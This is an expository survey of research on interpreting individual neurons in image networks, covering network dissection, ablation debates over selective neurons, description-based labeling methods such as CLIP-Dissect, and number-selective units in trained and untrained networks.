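Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced the crowd workers with a computer vision model. They studied VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. It was right 53.3% of the time, compared with 0.27% for guessing. Its last convolutional layer has 512 neurons, each with a map of 14 by 14 activations. Their method, network dissection, has five steps:

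1. Run the network on photographs that were not in its training set, and enlarge every activation map to the size of the photograph.
2. For each neuron *u*, find the threshold *t*ᵤ that its activation exceeds at exactly 1% of all positions in all photographs.
3. Run a segmentation model, a separate network that labels every pixel with what it shows, on the same photographs. The one they used covers 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
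4. For every neuron *u* and concept *c*, compute the overlap between the positions where the neuron fires and those where the concept is present.
5. Label the neuron with the concept that has the highest overlap, and count it as a detector if the overlap is above 4%.

The measure of overlap is IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{P(c\text{ is present and }a_u>t_u)}{P(c\text{ is present or }a_u>t_u)}$$

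Here *a*ᵤ is the neuron's activation, and the probabilities refer to a position picked at random from all the photographs.

Bau and colleagues found detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours in the last convolutional layer. Two layers earlier, they found detectors for fewer kinds of object (28) but slightly more parts (25). Network dissection can only find concepts that are on its list. Later methods avoid this limit by describing neurons in free text.

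The fixed threshold keeps scores low, so an IoU of 4% does not necessarily mean that a neuron is a poor detector. The threshold is set so that each neuron fires on 1% of positions, which means it can overlap with a concept on at most 1% of positions. If the concept covers a larger share *f*, the area where either is present is at least *f*, so the IoU can't exceed 0.01/*f*, however good the neuron is. For a concept that covers less than 1%, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of *f*/0.01. A neuron that fires on a random 1% of positions would score 0.01*f*/(0.01 + 0.99*f*).

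| Share of positions the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU of random firing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 100% | 0.50% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.84% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.92% |
| 25% | 4% | 0.97% |

Random firing never scores above 1%, so a neuron that reaches the 4% threshold is well above chance. But no neuron can reach 4% for a concept that covers more than a quarter of all positions, and scores for different concepts are not comparable. A score of 9% is close to the highest possible for a concept that covers a tenth of all positions, but poor for one that covers a hundredth.

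The segmentation model also makes mistakes. Its average IoU is 23.4% for objects, so even a neuron that located an object perfectly would score lower wherever the model was wrong.

### The airplane neuron

A low IoU can be misleading. Neuron 150 in the last convolutional layer fires on airplanes, although its IoU is only 9.0%. Five of the 365 scene categories relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but these labels don't indicate whether a photograph contains an airplane, and many of the photographs don't contain one.

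Bau and colleagues don't report how much of the total area airplanes cover, but a rough guess is enough to interpret the score. Suppose that airplanes fill a fifth of every photograph in the five aviation categories and appear nowhere else. With equally many photographs per category, they then cover 0.27% of all positions. The threshold makes the neuron fire on almost four times that area, so the highest possible IoU is 27%. A score of 9.0% would mean that the neuron fires on 38% of the airplane area and that about 90% of its firing falls elsewhere, compared with 73% for a perfect airplane neuron.

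A second test avoids these problems. Bau and colleagues used the neuron to classify whole images from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include airliners and warplanes. They labelled an image "airplane" if the neuron's peak activation anywhere in it exceeded 23.4, and this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. The scene network had not trained on ImageNet, so the neuron's success doesn't depend on some peculiarity of the scene photographs.

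Neuron 150 predicts airplanes well for a single neuron with one threshold, but that doesn't make it a usable airplane detector. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are airplanes, so if the neuron is right 85.6% of the time on both airplanes and other images, only about one in 85 of the images above the threshold shows an airplane. The information about airplanes isn't confined to this neuron either, since Bau and colleagues found that more than one neuron matched the concept.

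### Deleting neurons from the classifier

To test whether the network uses its object detectors, Bau and colleagues set neurons in the last convolutional layer to zero and left everything else unchanged. They measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others, using balanced accuracy, so that guessing scores 50%. They ranked the neurons by how much damage each caused on the training photographs when deleted alone, then measured the effect of deleting whole groups on held-out photographs. This prevents the selection effect from inflating the damage. For ski resorts they found:

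| Neurons deleted | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, these figures mean that it recognised about 63% of ski resorts when intact, 28% without the four neurons and 7% without the 20. This result is typical of the 365 categories. On average, deleting the 20 most important neurons for a category lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while deleting the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

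Bau and colleagues chose the neurons by how much damage removing them caused, without regard to their labels, so the labels of the top four, which are snow, mountains, houses and trees, provide an independent check. As further evidence, neurons that were among the four most important for many categories tended to have higher IoU scores than neurons that were important for one category or none.

Adversarial attacks, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, gave similar evidence. When an attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom, activations fell in the neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees. They rose in the neurons for beds, people's heads and sofas, although the picture contained none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked images, activations changed most in the neurons that mattered most for the original category and the false one.

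The ablations are good evidence that this network uses these 20 neurons to recognise ski resorts, but they don't show that the other 492 lack the information. The later layers had learned to rely mainly on the 20, and Bau and colleagues didn't retrain those layers after the deletion. A new classifier trained on the remaining 492 neurons might do much better than 53.5%, since studies of network compression have found that a network can often regain its accuracy through retraining after losing many of its neurons.

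### Neurons in an image generator

A network might learn about objects from the scene labels themselves, since people chose to label a hangar and a runway as different places. Bau and colleagues therefore also studied generators, networks that turn random numbers into realistic pictures. A generator is trained without labels, against a second network trained to distinguish its pictures from real photographs. Their generator passed 512 random numbers through 15 convolutional layers to produce an image of a kitchen.

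The researchers applied network dissection to the generator by running the segmentation model on the pictures it produced. The fifth layer had the most variety, with 19 neurons specific to whole objects and 41 to parts of objects. A neuron in a generator activates before the picture exists, so its activation is part of the computation that draws the object, not a detection of it.

One neuron, number 314, matched windows. A threshold of 8.03 on its peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated kitchen would have a large window, defined as one filling more than 5% of the picture. Some kitchens had large windows even though the neuron had not activated, so other neurons must also be able to produce them.

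The next experiments used a generator of outdoor pictures of churches. Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons in its fourth layer by their IoU with trees and set the top 20 to zero. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This is a stricter test of the labels than the ski-resort experiment, because Bau and colleagues picked the neurons for their match with trees before measuring the effect of deleting them. But almost half of the tree area remained, so the 20 neurons don't account for all the trees.

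They also clamped the 20 neurons that best matched doors at a high activation, one position at a time. A door usually appeared if the position was on a building, especially where there had been a window, and its size and style suited the building. In the sky or on a tree, the same activations almost never produced a door. So these neurons can cause a door to appear, but whether they do depends on the activations around them. Calling them "the door neurons" is slightly misleading, because they are only part of the mechanism.

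### Do selective neurons matter?

While this research was under way, a group at DeepMind reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each neuron was for one of the categories that its network had learned to recognise. Their index is

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

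where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the category that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average on all the others. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every category and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

They then deleted neurons one at a time and measured how much the network's overall error rose. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity had almost no relation to the rise in error (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the correlation was −0.428, so deleting more selective neurons tended to raise the error less. They concluded that trying to understand networks by studying highly selective neurons "may be misleading".

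Other results in the paper also suggested that networks that do well on new pictures depend less on any single neuron. Networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels got worse faster as neurons were removed than networks that had learned real ones. Among 200 networks trained on the same pictures, the five that did best on new pictures were less affected by deletions than the five that did worst.

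This contradicts the work on object detectors less directly than it appears to, for two reasons. The first is that a neuron can detect a concept without being very selective for any one category. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 categories are animals, so a perfect animal detector, with an activation of 6 on every animal and 0 on everything else, would have a selectivity of only (6 − 3.33)/(6 + 3.33), or 0.29. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features. But they got similar results when they repeated their analysis with mutual information, which takes into account a neuron's information about several categories at once, so this difference doesn't fully explain their findings.

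The other reason is that overall accuracy is a poor measure of a specialised neuron's effect. In a network with 365 equally common categories, losing one category completely lowers overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. This was the main point of the reply by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. When they deleted a neuron that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Deleting a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, deletion lowered accuracy on at least one category by more than 10 points.

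The last figure comes from picking the worst of 365 categories for each neuron, and some category will always look bad by chance. With 200 test images per category, suppose a deletion changes the network's answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on a random 5% of images. The net change for a category would then have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the worst of 365 categories would lose nearly 5 points. Chance could therefore explain some of the smaller drops, but not losses of 15 or 23 points.

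Zhou, Sun and colleagues also ran a control for this problem. They randomly rotated the layer's activations so that each new axis was a mixture of many neurons, then deleted one axis at a time. Chance inflates the damage to the worst-hit category just as much here, yet deleting a mixture did less damage to its worst-hit category than deleting a neuron did. The categories' dependence on single neurons is therefore not just an effect of removing any 256th of the layer.

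Their most persuasive result comes from a simple classifier they trained to predict, from a neuron's IoU scores with various concepts, which scene category would lose the most accuracy if the neuron were deleted. They fitted it on three networks and tested it on two others that had started from different random weights. It picked the right category out of 365 for 38.7% of neurons. One can therefore infer a good deal about a neuron's function from what it responds to, even in a network the classifier wasn't fitted on.

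The reply confirmed the original finding that selectivity doesn't predict damage to overall accuracy. The two groups only disagreed about which measure of damage matters. Accuracy on bedrooms is clearly the better measure for finding out whether a network uses its bed neuron, but it may not be for finding out what makes a network good overall.

### Training networks to be less selective

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need to develop selective neurons, which deleting neurons from a trained network cannot show. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of all neurons. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. With selectivity reduced to 0.12, the network was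 as accurate as one trained normally. Rewarding selectivity always lowered accuracy, to about 25% with the strongest reward.

A network could satisfy the penalty without becoming less selective overall, for example by spreading a bed detector over several neurons that are individually unselective. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combination of neurons with the highest selectivity. This combination was more selective than single neurons, as expected, but its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity and not just spread it across neurons.

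These experiments show that a network can recognise images well with neurons that are much less selective, but an ordinary network may still use the selective neurons it has. A classifier without a bed neuron may be possible, and may even be better, but the classifier that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested had one and got bedrooms wrong without it. The penalty applied to selectivity for the labelled categories, so the experiments leave open whether a scene network could do without neurons for objects.

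### Are they really detectors?

Gale and colleagues raised a different objection, about how well the neurons predict their labels. They scored thousands of neurons in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet by informedness, which is the share of a category's images that activate the neuron above a threshold, plus the share of other images that don't, minus 1. Informedness equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1, so the airplane neuron's balanced accuracy of 85.6% corresponds to 0.71. Their best neuron, which responded to monarch butterflies, reached 0.91, or a balanced accuracy of 95.5%. The airplane neuron's score is respectable by comparison, given that its network had no airplane label, while AlexNet had one for monarchs.

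But for every neuron they examined, at least 96% of the images above the best threshold belonged to other categories. As with the airplane neuron, this is because each category makes up a tiny part of the images.

Gale and colleagues also examined the neurons that network dissection had rated as the best bus detectors in three networks. On average, buses activated these neurons more than other things did, but no single category accounted for 75% of the 60 most activating images in any of the three networks. The comparison is slightly unfair to network dissection, which scores individual positions in photographs of scenes, whereas this test scored whole ImageNet pictures. Still, the result shows that a good IoU score doesn't guarantee that a neuron can classify images.

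They say that calling these neurons "detectors" is partly a matter of terminology, and they accept that deleting selective neurons tends to hurt recognition of the matching categories. They think such neurons respond to some unknown feature that is more common in one category than in others. All the ablation results are compatible with this view, since a neuron that fires on white, sloping surfaces could be essential for recognising ski resorts without being a snow detector.

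### Prediction and use come apart

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared the neurons that predict a category with those the network uses to recognise it. They divided each layer's neurons into 16 equal groups by how selective they were for a category and how strongly they activated on average. For each group, they trained a probe to recognise the category. They also deleted the group and counted how many places the correct answer dropped in the network's ranking of 1,000 possible answers. They did this for 50 categories in AlexNet and eight in each of three other networks.

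Probes worked best on neurons that responded either more or less to the category than to other images. Neurons that responded less are useful to a probe because their low activity helps identify the category, but deleting them had no effect on the network's ability to identify it. Deleting neurons that were both selective for the category and strongly active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, deleting these neurons lowered the rank of the correct answer for bookcases by nearly 300 places. The neurons that predict a category therefore only partly overlap with those the network needs to identify it, and a high probe score is a poor guide to which neurons to delete.

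A neuron's position in the network explains some of the remaining disagreement. Morcos and colleagues had noticed that their negative correlation came mostly from early layers. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), which Morcos and Leavitt co-wrote, followed this up in ResNet-50, a deeper network trained on ImageNet. In the early and middle layers of the fully trained network, deleting the most selective neurons did less damage than deleting random ones, but it did more damage in the last group of layers, close to where Bau and colleagues and Zhou, Sun and colleagues found their most specific neurons.

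The selective neurons in the early and middle layers were largely left over from the start of training. Selectivity in those layers rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and then fell. Penalising selectivity from the start did lasting harm to the network's accuracy, but the same penalty made little difference when it began with the second pass. Deleting neurons from a finished network would not reveal this, because the neurons had mattered while the network was still learning.

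### Where the dispute stands

Recent work mostly treats the conflicting results as answers to different questions. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) compares the two 2018 papers and attributes their different conclusions to their measures, since one measured selectivity and the other measured the loss of accuracy on particular categories. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) applies the category-by-category measure to a general-purpose audio model. Setting 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz to zero affected musical genre classification more than silencing random neurons did.

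Redundancy still makes it hard to test whether a single neuron matters. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that, in a language model with an unusual design, deleting a single neuron with a clear meaning hardly changed the model's predictions, because many other neurons carried the same feature. The paper recommends deleting the feature's direction, a weighted combination of neurons, which removes the feature from all of them at once. This tests whether the network uses the feature, but not whether a particular neuron matters.

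It is also unclear how far the findings from AlexNet and VGG-16 apply to today's much larger networks. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs in separately trained models, including vision models with up to 5 billion weights. A model with ten times as many neurons had only about three to five times as many of these shared neurons, so they make up a smaller share of the neurons in larger models. As models grew, the shared neurons became more likely to have a single clear meaning, while the other neurons became less likely to.

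Dravid and colleagues judged the meaning of neurons in vision models by showing GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most. Like the crowd workers' 60 images, these cover only the top of a neuron's activation range. The paper's deletion experiment used a language model, so we don't yet know whether large vision models depend on such neurons the way the scene classifier depended on its snow and mountain neurons.

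## Object classifiers found by description in a network trained on one child's experience

Network dissection labels each neuron with what it responds to. Someone who wants a rug classifier can then look up a neuron labelled "rug" and read its activation. This avoids scoring every neuron on labelled pictures of rugs, but the result depends on the label being right. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test whether a network trained on one child's experience can recognise objects whose names never occurred in its training data.

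### What the network learned from

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a network called CVCL (Child's View for Contrastive Learning) on recordings from a head-mounted camera that a child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They used 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances addressed to the child, from 61 hours of video. This is about 1% of the child's waking time in that period.

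CVCL has a vision encoder, which turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and a language encoder, which does the same for an utterance. Training pushes the two lists to be similar when the frame and utterance come from the same moment, and dissimilar otherwise. To test the network, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four pictures, and counted the picture whose list was most similar to the word's as its answer. CVCL scored 61.6% on frames from the child's own videos, where guessing would score 25%, but only 34.7% on photographs of single objects from 64 categories against a white background.

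The vision encoder can usually tell these objects apart, despite the low score. A probe trained on the encoder's output for labelled pictures of this type scored 90.7%. CVCL seems to have had more trouble linking the objects to words, some of which were very rare in its training data. "Kayak", "pizza" and "desk" each had only three examples. The word test can't be run for rugs because "rug" is not in CVCL's vocabulary.

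### How CLIP-Dissect matches neurons to words

Ke and colleagues labelled the neurons with *CLIP-Dissect*, a method by Oikarinen and Weng (2022). It needs a set of unlabelled images, a list of words, and CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web. Like CVCL, CLIP can measure how well a word fits an image.

1. For each image *x*, use CLIP to compute a probability *p*(*t* | *x*) for every word *t* on the list.
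2. Run the network under study on the same images and record each neuron's average activation over all image positions.
3. Give each neuron the word that best fits the images that activate it most.

The best of the four measures of fit that Oikarinen and Weng tried is

$$\mathrm{sim}(t,k)=\sum_{x}\log\Big(1-m_k(x)\,\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big)\Big)-\lambda\log p(t)$$

where *m*ₖ(*x*) is the assumed probability that image *x* is a genuine example of what neuron *k* responds to. It falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. If CLIP gives "rug" a probability of 0.5 for the hundredth image, that image contributes log 0.515, or −0.66. If the probability is zero, it contributes log 0.03, or −3.5, so one odd image lowers the score without ruling the word out. The last term, with λ set to 1, penalises words that fit the top images of many neurons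 in the layer.

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the output neurons of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct label is the class name. Choosing from the 1,000 class names, the method labelled 95% of the neurons correctly, compared with 15.9% for a simpler measure that gives weight to all images. Neurons in the middle of a network have no known correct label, so two people judged whether the descriptions fitted the ten most activating images. On average, they found a good match for 65.5% of the neurons. Even for the neurons with the clearest labels, many images from the top 1% or 5% of activations were only loosely related to the description.

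### The NeuronClassifier

Ke and colleagues call their procedure NeuronClassifier:

1. Label every neuron in the vision encoder, choosing from 30,427 words. The list combines CVCL's vocabulary, 30,000 common English words and the names of all the test classes. Network dissection can replace CLIP-Dissect in this step.
2. Take the neurons whose label is the target word, and keep the one that fits it best.
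3. Show the network four pictures and choose the one that activates this neuron most.

The test pictures came from a set of 3,406 photographs in 200 classes, again of single objects on a white background. The labelling found neurons for 31 classes whose names were in CVCL's vocabulary and for 49 whose names were not, such as rug, stapler and calculator. The comparison networks were CLIP, the ImageNet classifier ResNeXt-50, and DINO-S. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) introduced DINO-S, which was trained on the same child's video without any words.

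| Network and method | Name in vocabulary | Name not in vocabulary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCL, matching words to pictures | 36.2% | impossible | impossible |
| CVCL, one neuron | 79.5% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| DINO-S, one neuron | 77.5% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| ResNeXt-50, one neuron | 88.2% | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| CLIP, one neuron | 91.6% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| CLIP, matching words to pictures | 98.8% | 96.9% | 97.4% |

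A single neuron did more than twice as well as CVCL's own word matching. Part of the gain may come from leaving out difficult classes, since the 31 classes are about half of the 64 that Vong and colleagues tested. But the 31 include kayak, pizza and desk, which suggests that the vision encoder can pick out objects whose names the network rarely encountered.

### The neurons formed without words

Ke and colleagues conclude that CVCL acquired visual concepts beyond its vocabulary. This is less surprising given how its vision encoder was trained. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) explains that the encoder first learned from the child's video alone. Its weights then stayed fixed while CVCL learned words, except in a final step that converts the encoder's output into a form comparable with words. The neurons that Ke and colleagues labelled have activation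 maps, so they come before this step, and words can't have influenced any of them, including the kayak and rug neurons.

This explains why vocabulary made so little difference to the scores, and why DINO-S did equally well. The division into known and unknown words is also rough, since "ceilingfan" and "golfball" count as outside the vocabulary although "fan" and "ball" are inside it.

The study is therefore better evidence about what a network can learn from video. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, had already trained networks on the same child's video without words. Their best version was trained to tell which 288-second stretch of video a frame came from. The networks distinguished 26 everyday categories well, but only with a classifier that took a full layer as input and had been trained on labelled frames. Ke and colleagues add that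 a single neuron can do fairly well for some objects.

The paper also compares the ages at which people say they learned the words. The average was 5.0 years for classes in the vocabulary and 6.8 for classes outside it, which the paper interprets as a sign that the network's visual understanding is more advanced than its language. But adults use early words when they talk to a toddler, so the words missing from the recordings would tend to be words people learn later, regardless of what the network had learned. It would be better to compare missing words that have a matching neuron with missing words that don't.

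### Early and late layers

Ke and colleagues compared how the layers of CVCL and of networks trained on web images responded to the same ImageNet pictures. The early layers responded similarly, but CVCL's last group of layers had very little similarity to any layer of CLIP or ResNeXt-50. Network dissection also found that the early layers of CVCL and the ImageNet classifier were alike, with mostly neurons for a similar variety of simple features such as colours, while CVCL's later layers had neurons for fewer kinds of objects and scenes than the classifier's.

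Ke and colleagues favour a lack of variety in the child's surroundings as the explanation. The camera's viewpoint may also contribute, since *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* reports that networks trained on such video tend to respond more to backgrounds and less to objects.

### How much of the accuracy is due to selection?

Ke and colleagues labelled and tested the neurons on the same photographs. A neuron got the label "rug" because CLIP detected rugs in the pictures that activated it, and the test then measured whether pictures of rugs activate it. This allows a selection effect, which is large here because an average class has only 17 pictures. If the 2,048 neurons in the encoder's last convolutional layer had random activations, the best neuron for a class of 17 pictures would, by chance, pick the right picture out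 of four about 50% of the time.

The real inflation is probably smaller, because Ke and colleagues chose neurons by their fit to a word, not directly by their accuracy. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the 78% accuracy, but the 25% expected from guessing is too low a baseline. The labels alone are weak evidence, because the labelling also found neurons for about 28% of the classes in a copy of CVCL with random weights, compared with 40% to 50% in the trained network, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

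Testing the neurons on held-out photographs would fix this. CLIP scores 97.4%, so its labels are almost as good as human labels here. Researchers could also use them to score every neuron in the ordinary way and see whether the neuron with the right description is the most accurate.

### Describe-and-Dissect on new classes

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, ran a test that avoids this overlap. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, writes its own descriptions instead of choosing from a list. A captioning model describes the images that activate a neuron most, and crops of the regions that activate it most, and GPT-3.5 condenses the captions into five candidate descriptions. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each candidate. The method ranks candidates higher if their pictures activate the neuron strongly and resemble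 the original images.

Bai and colleagues used it to describe neurons in the last group of convolutional layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each class in three other datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the scene collection Places365), they picked the neuron whose description was closest in meaning to the class name and measured the AUROC of its average activation. When several neurons shared the closest description, they averaged those neurons' scores. For comparison, they repeated the test with MILAN, an earlier method for describing neurons that was trained on human descriptions of 20,000 of them.

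| Dataset | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.591 | 0.704 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.651 | 0.740 |
| Places365 | 0.650 | 0.709 |

Both methods beat chance on all three datasets, so their descriptions carry information about classes that were not used to choose them. But 0.74 is not very good for a classifier. On average, about 2,600 of the 9,900 CIFAR-100 test images outside a given class would activate the neuron more than an image from that class does.

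The CVCL neurons did better, but on easier pictures. If a share *u* of the other pictures activates the neuron less than the correct one does, the correct one has probability *u*³ of activating it more than each of three random others. AUROC is the average of *u*, and four-way accuracy is the average of *u*³, so an accuracy of 77.8% implies an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.92.

Bai and colleagues don't report how well the best neuron would have done if they had searched with labels. The modest scores may therefore reflect poor descriptions, or the network may have no good neuron for many of these classes.

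### What descriptions offer, and how they fail

Selecting neurons by description is fast and covers many concepts at once. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes. It can also find neurons for things that don't appear in the images it uses. Using CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of birds, it labelled 22 of 59 output neurons for birds with the right species. This makes the method useful for finding candidate neurons, which researchers can then test on a small set of labelled examples.

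This method takes its labels from CLIP or a captioning model, which also introduces some of the errors. For example, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably detects stripes. In a test with one zebra and three household objects, that neuron would appear to be an excellent zebra classifier.

Vague descriptions are harder to notice. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to dogs and cats but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. People who see only the images that activate it would approve the label "animal", but as an animal classifier the neuron would miss half of the six pictures in the example. Bai and colleagues found that labeling every neuron "depictions" matched a collection of human descriptions better on average than any method they tested. They attribute this to the human descriptions, which were often inconsistent.

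Labeling neurons is easier when the word list contains the correct labels. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced 20,000 common words with the ImageNet class names, the average similarity between their labels and the correct ones rose from 0.53 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. Bai and colleagues left list-based methods out of one of their comparisons for this reason. Ke and colleagues' list was much longer, but it included class names such as "toyrabbit" and "powerstrip", which a method that writes its own descriptions would be unlikely to produce. A method that uses a fixed list also labels every neuron, even if no word on the list fits. Oikarinen and Weng suggest treating a neuron as having no clear meaning if its similarity score is below a set minimum, as it was for 22% of the neurons they studied in ResNet-50.

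Many neurons can share a label. Ke and colleagues kept only the best match, so it is unclear how many other neurons would have done as well. They also did not delete any neurons to test whether the network used them. In a network that classifies satellite images, Describe-and-Dissect labelled 42% of the neurons in one layer "fishing". Deleting them all left the accuracy on each of the ten land cover types unchanged to two decimal places, so these neurons were probably almost inactive on satellite images. Deleting the 30% labelled "pink" or "purple" cut the average accuracy from 95% to 24%, although neither colour has an obvious connection to the task.

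## Neurons that respond to the number of objects, in trained and untrained networks

People and many other animals can estimate how many objects they see without counting them. Even newborn infants have this ability, which psychologists call the number sense. Neuroscientists have also found cells in monkeys' brains that respond most strongly to a particular number of items, including in monkeys that had no training with numbers. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, tested whether such cells could be a by-product of learning to recognise objects. They searched an object classifier for neurons that respond to how many objects an image contains. (This has nothing to do with grammatical number, the difference between singular and plural.)

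Their convolutional network had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, and it classified 49.9% of new photographs correctly. Its last convolutional layer has 768 filters, each with a map of 7 by 7 activations. As is usual in research on number, this section counts every position in every map as a separate neuron, which gives the layer 37,632 neurons.

### Dots, controls and the selection test

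Nasr and colleagues showed the network images with 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30 dots. More dots normally cover more area and sit closer together, so a neuron could seem to respond to number when it really responds to one of these other properties. To control for this, they made three sets of images:

- In the standard set, the dots are circles with a radius of about 7 pixels at random positions.
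- In the first control set, the dots always cover 1,200 pixels in total, and the average distance between them stays between 90 and 100 pixels.
- In the second control set, the dots have different shapes, and for numbers above four the smallest convex outline around them all is a pentagon of constant circumference.

Each set had seven images for each of the 16 numbers, for a total of 336 images across all sets. Nasr and colleagues then ran an analysis of variance (ANOVA) on every neuron, which tests whether its average activation differs between groups of images by more than expected by chance. They called a neuron number-selective if its activation depended significantly on the number of dots (*p* < 0.01), but not on the set or on the combination of set and number. By this definition, 3,601 neurons (9.6%) were number-selective.

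Chance explains only a small part of this. If the activations were pure noise, 1% of neurons would pass the first condition and 99% would pass each of the other two. About 0.98% of neurons, or 369, would pass all three.

Each selective neuron has a preferred number, the one with the highest average activation, and its activation falls off gradually on both sides. Noise would not produce this gradual decline, because a chance peak at eight dots does not predict a neuron's activation at six or ten. The tuning curves were wider for larger numbers but had almost the same width on a logarithmic scale, as they do for cells in monkeys' brains. Most of the selective neurons (78%) preferred six or fewer dots. For 1,243 of the selective neurons, the preferred number was 1 or 30, the ends of the range, where one cannot distinguish a peak from a steady fall or rise.

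Nasr and colleagues also tested whether the selective neurons contain enough information to compare two images. They trained a small additional network to decide from these neurons' activations whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right on 81% of new pairs, and they report a chance level of 50%. They chose the second number from five multiples of the first (0.4, 0.7, 1, 1.3 and 1.6), so the chance level is 50% only if matching pairs were much more common than pairs at any other multiple. If all five were equally common, always answering "different" would score 80%. The network's errors are better evidence that it could tell numbers apart, because it confused numbers more often when they were close together or large, as people do.

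However, this result used thousands of neurons and a classifier trained on labelled pairs, so it does not show that any single neuron is good at the task. Nasr and colleagues also did not repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen neurons, which might have done just as well.

### The same neurons without training

Nasr and colleagues concluded that number selectivity can arise from exposure to natural images. Other researchers soon found it in untrained networks too. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights in each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, which kept the weights' values but destroyed the patterns formed by training. The shuffled network still had neurons tuned to particular numbers of dots. The same group published the full study in 2021, with Kim as first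 author.

*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) applied the same test to Nasr and colleagues' architecture with new random weights and found that 12.8% of the neurons were number-selective, more than in the trained network. Their tuning curves also resembled those of monkey neurons, so this resemblance is not evidence of learning either.

Kim and colleagues explain such neurons as random combinations of simpler neurons whose activations rise or fall with the number of dots. Suppose that a neuron receives input from one rising neuron, *R*, and one falling neuron, *F*. It adds them up with random weights, subtracts a constant and turns negative results into zero:

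| Activation | 1 dot | 2 dots | 4 dots | 8 dots | 16 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* (rising) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| *F* (falling) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| *R* + 3*F* − 20 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| *R* + *F* − 7 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 3*R* + *F* − 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| *R* − *F* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Depending on the weights, the neuron responds most to two, four or eight dots, or its response keeps rising with the number of dots. The peaks appear because *R* levels off before *F* drops. If *R* and *F* each changed by a constant amount from one column to the next, every combination would be highest at one end.

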